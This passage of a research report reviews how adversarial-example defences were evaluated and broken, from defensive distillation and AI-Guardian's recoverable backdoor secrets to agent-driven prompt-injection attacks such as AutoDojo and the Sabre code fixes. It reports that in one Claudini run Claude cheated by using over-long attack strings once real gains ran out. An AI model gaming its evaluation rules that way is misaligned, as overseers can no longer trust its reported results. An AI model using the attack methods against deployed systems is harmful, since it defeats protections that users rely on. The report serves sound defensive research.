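Carlini and Wagner, then both at Berkeley, published their first attack in July 2016, about two months after the conference. They started from JSMA, whose original version uses the logits instead of the softmax output. That version treats a rise from −100 to −90 in one logit as just as important as a fall from 10 to 0 in another, though only the second has any real effect on the probabilities. Distillation makes this weakness much worse by enlarging all the logits.

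Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by the temperature and using the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the formula for choosing pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, well within the original limit of 112. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

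Days later, on 19 July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a further success for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, without mentioning the break. They tested the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction the gradient indicates. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. This was a second fixed attack that relied on the gradients distillation suppresses, so the result added little evidence of robustness.

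In August came the fuller paper, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their method treats an attack as a search for the change δ to an image x that minimises

size of δ + c × f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the wrong label that the attacker wants is behind the leading label:

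f = (highest logit among the other labels) − (logit of the wanted label), or 0 if this is negative

Because f uses logits, it still has a slope when the probabilities are flat. In the example above, the logit for 1 starts 300 below the logit for 7 and gains 20 with every 0.01 of brightening, which gives the search a direction to follow. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. The attacker tries different values and keeps the smallest that works. This also compensates for the inflated logits, since a network with logits 100 times larger needs a c that is 100 times smaller.

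Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on undefended networks. The worst version, which earlier researchers had recommended most often, produced changes about three times as large as the best version did. A designer could therefore run a reasonable-looking attack and overestimate robustness even without gradient masking.

They built versions of the attack for three measures of how much an image was changed, and all three succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. They counted an attack as a success however large the change, so the success rate means little without the average size of the changes. The averages below are for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

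| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the Euclidean distance their attack had to move an image by about 80%, but the changes were still tiny. Even for the hardest wrong label on MNIST, the attack had to change only 36 pixels on average. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as in the original paper, but the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change their own attack needed.

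A second method needed no gradients from the distilled network. It altered images until an ordinary network was very confident in the wrong label, then tested them on the distilled network. When the wrong label's logit had to exceed every other logit by at least 40, almost all of the images also fooled the distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough for images to transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made this attack somewhat harder but did not stop it.

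### An award for the refutation

In 2017, a year after publishing the defence, IEEE S&P published the August paper and gave it the Distinguished Student Paper Award, one of three awards for papers that year (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2017). The paper refuted a robustness claim that the conference had accepted on weak evidence.

Reviewers for Euro S&P, the European sister conference, judged *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* less favourably. They found "no real insights" in it, and one wrote that it was not a security paper. Awan quotes these reviews in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. The quotations come from a retrospective that Carlini wrote in 2022, so they are one author's selection of his worst reviews.

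The defence's designers accepted the result within a year. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, wrote that attackers could now evade the original method, and named gradient masking as one of the causes. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an eleventh class for suspicious inputs. This variant labelled 97.28% of normal MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

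They also changed their testing, adding an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's and using adversarial examples from defended and undefended substitute networks to check for masking. They reported that one attack still evaded the variant over a range of settings, and called their evaluation preliminary.

### Nine defences at ICLR

Carlini and Wagner had recommended that designers test new defences with a powerful attack such as theirs, and this became common practice. But designers often ran the attack without adapting it to the defence they were testing. A defence could therefore block the strongest known attack for superficial reasons, just as distillation had blocked JSMA.

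Athalye and colleagues tested how common this was among defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against attackers with full access. They left out two that came with proofs. Seven of the remaining nine relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the threat model in each paper. The table gives four examples.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
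|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a string of zeros and ones, plus training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards what an image-generating model considers likely | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The paper on random resizing considered a stronger attack that averaged over many random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack and succeeded on every image. The paper on the image-generating defence similarly dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult. A reviewer could have learned from either paper which attack its authors had not tried.

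The pixel coding in the first row made the network less robust, since the same training without it left about 50% of images correctly classified under attack. That training, called adversarial training, was one of the two defences whose claims survived. It repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered images. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031. Its designers had claimed less than many others and had run all the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

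Only four of the nine defences came with complete source code. Carlini and colleagues later recalled that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### What a reviewer can check from the paper

In 2019, nine researchers, including Carlini, Athalye and Papernot, turned these lessons into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Papernot had invented defensive distillation, the best-known broken defence. The group included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw.

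Some checklist items require code, but reviewers can check many by reading the paper. The table applies the main items to the original defensive distillation paper, which Papernot and colleagues wrote more than three years before the checklist existed.

| What to check | Defensive distillation |
|---|---|
| Does the threat model give the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits? | Yes. The attacker can read the network, wants a particular wrong label and may change 112 pixels |
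| Did the authors adapt an attack to the defence? | No |
| Did they use several attacks that work in different ways? | No, only JSMA |
| Do they report clean accuracy? | Yes |
| Do they show attack success rising with the budget until it reaches 100%? | No. The limit stayed at 112 pixels |
| Do attacks with many steps beat attacks with one? | They made no comparison |
| Do attacks with full access beat attacks that use no gradients? | They made no comparison |
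| Did they try adversarial examples from an undefended network? | No, although they noted that such examples often work on other networks |
| Do they give the attack's settings, and show that more steps would not help? | They give the main settings but do not test more steps |

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in two ways, by adapting an attack and by using adversarial examples from another network. These correspond to two of the gaps. A reviewer could have requested both experiments in one paragraph of a review.

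The checklist also warns against relying too much on particular attacks. The fast gradient sign method should never be the only attack in an evaluation, because its inventors designed it for speed and many weak defences stop it. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. If a defence trains on one attack, testing it only with that attack will probably overstate its robustness.

Reviewers should also check that a paper's robust accuracy counts an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first five of ten images, and a second fools it on the other five. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so a paper that reports only the stronger attack will give 50% as its robust accuracy. But an attacker can use both, so the true figure is 0%.

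Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences they knew of, does not satisfy them all. They ask readers not to use the list mechanically to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. It works better for finding faults, as when Carlini used impossible results in the Sabre paper to show that its evaluation was wrong. But a missing experiment shows only that a claim is unsupported, and someone still has to run the attack to find out whether it is false.

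### AutoAttack and the thirteen defences

Designers could follow this advice and still attack their own work half-heartedly. In 2020, researchers proposed two different remedies. One was AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released as a package of four attacks that needs no tuning, so a designer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the measure of success used in one of the PGD attacks, so the scaling that protected distilled networks would not affect that attack.

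Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from published papers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Reviewers can easily ask for it as a minimum and use it to compare papers that would otherwise each use different attacks.

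Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Adaptive attacks were by then the expected way to test a defence, and the designers had tried to carry them out, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen. They explained how they analysed each defence and arrived at an attack, so that others could learn the method. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

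In 2016 the problem was that designers had not tried adaptive attacks. By 2020 many had tried them but stopped too early, or had adapted the attack to a part of the defence that did not matter. The words "adaptive attack" in a paper therefore became much less reassuring to reviewers, who now had to judge how good the attack was. That takes much more expertise than noticing that an attack is missing.

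### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much a fixed package of attacks can establish, according to Talluri, who surveyed nine sources on robustness testing and found several incompatible approaches in use. One objection is that a new attack can change the ranking of defences. Talluri cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The argument for keeping a package is that it takes few resources to run and gives everyone the same test, while two teams' adaptive attacks may differ greatly in quality.

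Two results from 2025 show that masking can also affect methods that researchers trusted. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, but only under some training settings. Kassis and colleagues re-examined defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had tried too few of its random choices. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the defences' robustness collapsed.

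A separate dispute is about the threat model. Most of this work limits the attacker to small pixel changes of one kind, but real attackers have no such limit. In one benchmark that Talluri describes, researchers tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded in 2019 that the usual threat model is very limited, but they defended it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Researchers have since also applied adaptive attacks to defences for language models.

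The adaptive standard also has no natural stopping point, because a reviewer can always ask for one more attack. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, their first report on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should try known techniques against their own defence until it breaks or they run out of options.

They also used a test that can show when an attack is too weak. The tester retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the designers' attack on it. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example, the attack is too weak. The attack that had supported the defence's robustness claim succeeded only 60% of the time. A reviewer could ask for this success rate without inventing an attack, although a rate of 100% would not show that the attack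 is strong enough to break the real defence.

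## AI-Guardian and the use of language models to test defences

In 2023, four years after the checklist appeared, IEEE S&P accepted a defence whose evaluation ignored several items on it. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) reported that the defence, AI-Guardian, cut the success rate of adversarial examples from 97.3% to 3.2%. They also reported that each prediction took 0.36% longer and that accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.9%. That loss is remarkably small, since adversarial training makes a model noticeably worse at classifying such images.

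### A backdoor as protection

A backdoor is normally something an attacker plants. The attacker trains a model to work properly until a trigger appears in the image, such as a small patch in one corner, and then to give a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues planted a backdoor in their own model and kept its details secret. There are three secrets:

- a mask, which marks the pixels to overwrite
- a pattern, which gives the new values for those pixels
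- a permutation, which shuffles the labels, so that 7 might become 2

Training teaches the network to label an ordinary 7 as a 7, and a 7 carrying the trigger as a 2. When a user sends in a 7, the server stamps the trigger on it, the network answers 2, and the server looks up the permutation backwards and returns 7. If M is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for those to overwrite, Z is the pattern, P is the permutation and f is the network, then

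stamped image t(x) = M × x + (1 − M) × Z

final answer = P⁻¹(f(t(x)))

An attacker who has f but not the secrets can find a small change that makes f classify the 7 as a 1. Zhu and colleagues expected this change to stop working once the server stamped the image, so f would still output 2 and the user would still get 7. They also used some adversarial training.

In their threat model, the attacker has the network f and its gradients but not the secrets, and may send images to the server and see the ten scores it computes. Zhu and colleagues argued that the attacker would have to hack the server to get the trigger. On a poster about the work, they listed as limitations that the owner must keep the trigger secure and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee. They also wrote that existing methods for detecting backdoors could not recover the trigger. But those methods are fixed attacks,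 designed for someone who has a suspicious model and nothing to compare it with. Here the attacker has both the network and the server's scores, which makes the trigger much easier to recover.

### Results that could not be right

IEEE S&P began publishing meta-reviews a year later, so the committee's reasons for accepting the paper are not public. The paper's own plots gave good reasons to reject it. In his 2024 post, Carlini points to one where attackers succeed only about 30% of the time even though they may change each pixel by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. (His 2023 paper on the defence gives the figure as 2.0, which is just as impossible.)

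Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can turn any image into any other, and a larger budget adds nothing. For example, the attacker can replace a 7 with a genuine 1. This attack fails only if the server classifies the 1 as a 7, which a classifier with 98% clean accuracy hardly ever does, so the true success rate must be close to 100%. The secret trigger makes no difference, because the server adds it to every image and must still classify genuine 1s correctly.

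In another result, attackers succeed less than 15% of the time when they can replace the central 90% of the image. Carlini calls this impossible in the post. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) states more carefully that it is mathematically possible, but that the model would have to recognise digits from the edge of the image. Almost every MNIST digit lies entirely inside the central 90%, so the edge is nearly always blank.

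The plots also show attacks succeeding less often as the budget grows. AutoPGD, a version of PGD from the AutoAttack package, succeeded 20% of the time on MNIST at a budget of 0.75 and less than 10% of the time at 1.0. Every change allowed at 0.75 is also allowed at 1.0, so a competent attack can't do worse with the larger budget. Even 20% is far too low, because any budget of 0.5 or more allows an attacker to replace every image with a solid grey square, which would make about 90% of the answers wrong.

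A reviewer could have found all of this without running any code. Under the 2019 checklist, designers who rely on a secret should also show that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Zhu and colleagues did not try to extract theirs. They also did not define the set of possible triggers, beyond suggesting that users try different patterns, so nobody could calculate how hard a trigger would be to guess.

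### Recovering the secrets

Carlini recovered the three secrets one at a time.

1. **The mask.** He sent the server an all-black image, then 784 more, each with a different pixel turned white. If the ten scores stayed exactly the same, the server must have overwritten that pixel. This took 785 queries.
2. **The permutation.** Because training taught the network to call a stamped 7 a 2, a small change turns a 7 into a 2 more easily than into any other digit. Carlini tried every pair of digits, giving the search only ten steps so that it would succeed only on the easy pairs. He needed the network for this but not the server.
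3. **The pattern.** He started with a guess, stamped it on some images, ran them through his own copy of the network and compared the scores with the server's. Gradient descent then adjusted the guess until the scores matched. With ten scores per query and at most 784 unknown pixels, about 78 images are enough, and he could reuse the ones from the first stage.

Each stage worked on all 100 models that Carlini trained to test it. An attacker with all three secrets has a complete copy of the defended model and can run PGD on it as on any undefended network.

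The attack produced the chosen wrong digit 92% of the time on the official models and reduced their accuracy to 0%, using the same budget of 0.25 as Zhu and colleagues. Carlini summarises this as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of attempts that missed the chosen digit, since no image kept its correct label.

The attack uses the server's exact scores. Returning only the final label would block the first stage as Carlini describes it, because changing one pixel rarely changes the label. But he also developed an attack that needed no queries. He left it out of the main paper because it worked less well, though he still describes it as working well.

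Zhu and colleagues gave Carlini their source code and commented on drafts of his paper. He reports their response in one sentence, saying they acknowledge that the attack fools their defence.

### What GPT-4 did and what Carlini decided

Carlini had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write the attack code, and he published the whole conversation in an appendix. GPT-4 also drafted much of the paper from his bullet points. Before he had the official code, he described the defence in a few lines and GPT-4 wrote a working version. GPT-4's code for recovering the mask worked the first time. The official models later arrived in a different programming framework, and GPT-4 made several mistakes about array shapes before it produced code to convert them.

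Carlini came up with the ideas, including those that failed. He asked GPT-4 for changes to the mask attack that did not help. He then tried to recover the pattern before the permutation. GPT-4's code for this ran correctly, but the approach could not work. His first successful attack on the pattern took hundreds of thousands of queries, and he later replaced it with the one that needed fewer. He also fixed simple bugs by hand when that was quicker than explaining them.

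Carlini was sure he would have finished sooner by writing the code himself. GPT-4 produced code even when it had misunderstood the request, and it repeated errors he had already corrected. It saved him typing, but he still had to choose the target, recognise that the defence was weak and work out the order of the steps in the attack. Someone without his experience could not have broken the defence by giving GPT-4 the paper.

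### AutoAdvExBench

Two years later, in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models could get without such guidance. They collected published defences for image classifiers and had AI agents try to break them. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

| Stage of the search | Papers left |
|---|---|
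| Papers posted to a preprint archive over ten years | 612,495 |
| Possibly about attacks on learning systems, according to a simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defence, according to GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with public code, and different enough from the others | 211 |
| Code that the researchers could get to run | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and outsiders had reimplemented some defences. Most of the code that failed at the last stage needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The benchmark therefore excludes code that even experts could not get working, which probably makes the agents score higher than they would on a random sample of papers.

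The researchers added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course. These are also defences from the literature, rewritten for the course to be as short and clear as possible.

For each defence, the agent gets the code, 1,000 images and the usual perturbation budget. It may also get the paper, though having the paper did not help in early tests. The agent must return 1,000 altered images within the budget. A program then measures the model's accuracy on them, and the agent succeeds if that accuracy is less than half the clean accuracy.

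This score is easy to check, but it does not measure whether a defence is broken in the sense used in earlier sections. Suppose a defence with 90% clean accuracy claims 80% robust accuracy. An attack that reduces accuracy to 50% refutes the claim but still scores as a failure. If the defence had claimed only 40%, an attack that reduced accuracy to 42% would score as a success without refuting the claim. The researchers also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

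The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), appeared at ICML. The table combines its results with a result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the March version.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

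Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A test on tidy code can therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will do on the code that researchers publish.

The March version shows where the agents got stuck. The agent had to work through four steps, the same ones a human expert would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at that point, got this far on the 51 real defences:

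| Step | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Turn the defence into one function from an image to the model's output | 31 |
| Compute gradients through that function | 22 |
| Run an attack that takes one step along the gradient | 13 |
| Extend it to an attack with many steps | 11 |

Many of the models' failures were ordinary programming problems. Sixteen of the defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and no model broke any of them. The models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

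Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, a step had no usable gradient, so the model made one up from the sum of the image's pixels. This gradient was nonzero but didn't point in a useful direction. When a multi-step attack failed because of masking, the model never found the right fix. Masking is the most common reason for false robustness claims, so these agents were weakest on the problem reviewers most need help with.

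### Newer agents

These are 2025 figures, and more recent models have done much better on a related task. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an agent can break a particular defence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents instead invented general attack methods against language models. Each agent started with more than 30 published attacks and their results. It then wrote and tested a variation, and repeated this about 100 times without human help. The agents ran on models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

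The best new methods beat every published one, even after the researchers had tuned the published methods' settings. One test was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. The target model was trained to resist this. The agents had developed the new methods on other models and for a different task, but the best ones still succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

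Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known attacks, and agents that started with only one published attack did far worse. Most of the broken defences in the previous section also failed against known techniques applied with care. *Claudini* reasonably treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because its set-up made them run a complete attack to test even a small idea.

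*AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer to what a reviewer would need, because its automated attacker adapts to the defence under test. The attacker targets AI agents that carry out everyday tasks and uses a language model to improve its injections over several rounds. The table compares it with the best of four earlier adaptive attacks, all automated and given the same number of tries.

| Defence | Success of the best earlier attack | Success of AutoDojo |
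|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

DataFilter and Progent looked about equally strong under the earlier attacks, but AutoDojo got past DataFilter more than four times as often as it got past Progent. Although the 5.7% figure came from an adaptive attack, it greatly overstated DataFilter's robustness.

### How designers read a failed attack

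Designers have started to run attacks like these on their own defences before publishing them, and they draw different conclusions when the attacks fail. *CoDeL* (2026) reports success rates of 8.1% for AutoDojo and 12.4% for a second adaptive attack, and concludes that its defence holds. *APEX* (2026) also tried AutoDojo, which did little better than the original, non-adaptive attacks. The paper therefore leaves it out of the main stress tests, judging that it put too little pressure on the defence. It mentions the attempt in an appendix and limits its conclusion to the model tested. This reading is safer, because an attack that barely improves on a non-adaptive one may have failed to adapt.

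A third example is CodeShield, a defence in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) that trains a model to answer malicious requests with harmless decoy code. A language model acting as the attacker could revise its attack up to ten times per request. The revisions hardly raised the attack's success rate and in some cases lowered it, which the paper attributes to the variety of the decoys. The lower rates should have worried the designers for the same reason as AI-Guardian's plots, because an attacker who can revise an attack can also keep the original, so a stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one.

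The number of attempts can also be misleading. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes between an "adaptive" attacker who knows how the defence works and one who only keeps changing the attack in response to results. An automated tool can keep changing its attack for thousands of rounds without using any knowledge of the defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment from the same project, in which researchers collected successful injections with two attack tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other, and then retrained a model on each collection. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, losing 19 of 40 difficult tasks at its worst, compared with 11 for the other. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that a tool that finds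 one good trick tends to keep rewording it, so thousands of attacks may test only a few weaknesses.

### Automated attacks at review time

The conference rules described earlier do not require any adaptive attacks, automated or not. *Claudini* argues that attacks by AI agents should become the minimum that any new defence must withstand. The practical case for this is strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, while a reviewer may have six days for a paper and no experience of attacking classifiers. USENIX already collects most authors' code at submission, so an agent would usually have an implementation to attack.

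A successful attack is also easy to verify, and verification is necessary because agents sometimes cheat. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to use longer attack strings than the rules allowed. With images, measuring the saved files would catch this kind of cheating. Once the adversarial examples pass this check, it does not matter whether a person or a machine found them, or how well the attacker understood the defence.

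A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 of the 51 real defences. In 29 of those cases it never attacked the model with gradients, either because it never got the defence into a usable form (20 cases) or because it could not compute gradients (nine cases). If conferences counted such failures in a paper's favour, they would reward authors for messy code.

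Even when the agent works properly, surviving its attacks may be weak evidence that a defence's claim is true. Suppose 80 of 100 submitted defences make false claims, and an agent exposes 37% of these and flags none of the 20 true ones. It catches about 30 papers, a good return for a few hundred dollars, but about 50 of the 70 that survive still make false claims. A reviewer who knows that a paper has passed should lower the chance that its claim is false only from 80% to about 71%. If the agent exposed 87% of false claims, as the strongest ensemble did with the exercises, only about 10 of the 30 survivors would make false claims.

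Reviewers could learn more from a failed attack if they knew what weaknesses the agent could find. One way to check this is to give the agent a version of the defence with a known weakness, such as the retrained last layer from the previous section, and see whether the attack succeeds. Conferences could also ask authors for a short, clean version of the defended model, since the agents did much better on tidy code.

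Authors who know which agent the conference will use can run it themselves and adjust their defence until the agent fails to break it, in which case the conference's test adds almost nothing. Changing the agent each year would help, as would having a human expert attack the defences that survive. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still considered people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, though an expensive one. Using agents to reject the weakest papers first would leave the experts fewer defences to attack.

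## Sabre: four versions of one defence, each broken

A year after AI-Guardian, IEEE S&P accepted another defence paper whose figures contained impossible results. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed cleaning up each input before a classifier labels it, and claimed that this made models three times as robust as the state of the art. Carlini broke the released code by changing one line. Diallo and Patras produced three more versions, and he broke those too.

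### Filtering and rebuilding an input

Sabre first applies a spectral filter, which splits an image or a sound recording into waves of different frequencies. In an image, low frequencies carry the broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail, including much of the speckle that attacks tend to add. The filter adjusts to each input and removes some of these waves. A neural network then rebuilds the input from what is left, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Diallo and Patras assumed a white-box attacker and presented Sabre as a way to close the gap between clean and robust accuracy on several kinds of data.

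Such a defence can remove some changes to an image but not others, as a toy filter on two neighbouring pixels shows. The slow part of the pair is its average, and the fast part is the difference between the two. The filter keeps only the average and replaces both pixels with it. If both start at 0.4 and an attacker changes them to 0.7 and 0.1, the average is still 0.4, so the filter restores the original pixels. If the attacker instead brightens both to 0.7, the average is also 0.7, so the filter leaves the attack intact. A fair test of the defence therefore needs an attacker who takes the filter into account.

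### Warning signs in the paper

The first sign of a problem was the paper's MNIST result at a budget of 0.5. Carlini's blog post gives the figure as over 60%, but his attack paper quotes about 92.66%. Both exceed the solid-grey bound, so no later repair to the defence could make either figure correct.

The second sign was in the results on speech commands, short recordings of spoken words. Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and about 95% under attack. An attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under attack can never be higher than accuracy without one, and a reader can see this without knowing about gradients or image classifiers.

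Carlini also objected that the paper compared Sabre with a weak adversarially trained model. If "three times as robust" means three times the robust accuracy, the best earlier defence can't have scored above 33.3%. But in 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and it kept 47% accuracy at the usual budget. There is even less room for improvement on MNIST, where Carlini gives 95% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 as an example of what the strongest papers claim.

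Finally, the paper contained no attack designed for Sabre, which was the most serious gap.

### The first version: a needless substitute gradient

The bug was in how the attack computed its gradients. Sabre's code used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which treats a step as leaving the input unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues, who named the method, had applied it to rounding steps. Sabre's code applied it to the whole cleaning process, which already had a usable gradient, so the attack chose its changes as if the input were never cleaned.

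The toy filter shows how much damage this does. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.6 − 3 × (first pixel) + 2 × (second pixel), where a positive score means a correct answer, and the budget is 0.3.

| Gradient the attacker uses | Pixels after the attack | Pixels after the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Substitute that ignores the filter | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
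| Real gradient through the filter | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | −0.1 |

An attacker who follows the substitute gradient brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which is the kind of change the filter removes. With the real gradient, the attacker brightens both pixels, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

Carlini deleted the BPDA wrapper from that one line and left the rest of the designers' attack unchanged. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. Anyone who had searched the original code for BPDA might well have taken the wrapper as evidence of a careful test.

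The designers could have caught the bug by changing one pixel slightly and measuring the score. In the example, the substitute gradient predicts that brightening the second pixel by 0.01 will raise the score by 0.02, but the score falls by 0.005.

### The second version: a slope that pointed the wrong way

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new one. The new release added a step that rounded the pixel values, which the paper did not describe.

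The line of code that Carlini quotes from this version sets the rounding precision according to the budget. It rounds pixels to whole numbers at budgets of 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place at smaller budgets. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, every pixel therefore becomes black or white. This gives some real protection, because an attacker can't push a fully black pixel past 0.3, and it rounds back to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across 0.5, and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

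The same idea works much less well on colour photographs. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.031, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5. Rounding then turns a change of 0.03 into one of 0.1. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could do this to about 63% of them.

The code used a smooth imitation of rounding so that attacks would still have a slope to follow, but Carlini found that the slope pointed the wrong way, which is worse for an attack than having no slope. In the earlier example, a single pixel starts at 0.40, the score is 1.3 − 2 × (rounded value), and the attacker needs to lower the score by brightening the pixel to 0.70. If the imitation returns 0.399 for a pixel of 0.41, brightening appears to raise the score slightly, so the attacker darkens the pixel instead. After three steps the pixel is at 0.10 and the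 score has risen from 0.50 to 1.10.

BPDA was the right technique for this version, but this time the designers had left it out. Carlini again changed one line, wrapping the rounding step in BPDA, and robust accuracy fell below baseline levels. He sent Diallo and Patras this attack about six weeks before he published on 6 May 2024.

These two edits change only the direction in which the attack searches. They don't affect what the defence does to an image or how far the attacker may alter it, so they could not have let the attack exceed its budget. Fort (2025) documented that error in an attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Anyone with the repository can repeat Carlini's edits.

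### The third and fourth versions

Diallo and Patras responded to the second attack by saying that their fix was incomplete and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10. They sent the new code around 27 May, three weeks after Carlini published and nine weeks after he sent them the attack. The changes came to about 300 lines, and Carlini notes that the paper described none of them.

This version made the input discrete by forcing values onto a limited set of levels, which masks gradients just as ordinary rounding does. Carlini commented out one line while running the attack, and robust accuracy was 0% again. He wrote in his post that there was nothing new to learn from this third break.

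In the fourth version, a reversed sign made the attack step in the wrong direction. With this error, each step makes the model more confident in the right answer, so running the attack for longer makes the defence look stronger. A designer can catch this by printing the score after each step. Carlini last revised his paper on 1 July, eight weeks after its first version.

### The designers' reply

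To explain the speech results, Diallo and Patras argued that the recordings contained noise even before any attack and that Sabre raised accuracy by removing it. Carlini answered that, in that case, an attack that did nothing would be stronger than the attacks in the paper.

His answer is correct. Removing noise could explain why a model with Sabre does better than one without it, on clean and attacked recordings alike, but not why the same defended model does better on attacked recordings than on clean ones. The explanation would make sense if the 83.57% came from a model without the filter and the 95% from a model with it, but then the figures would compare two different systems and wouldn't measure how much harm the attack did.

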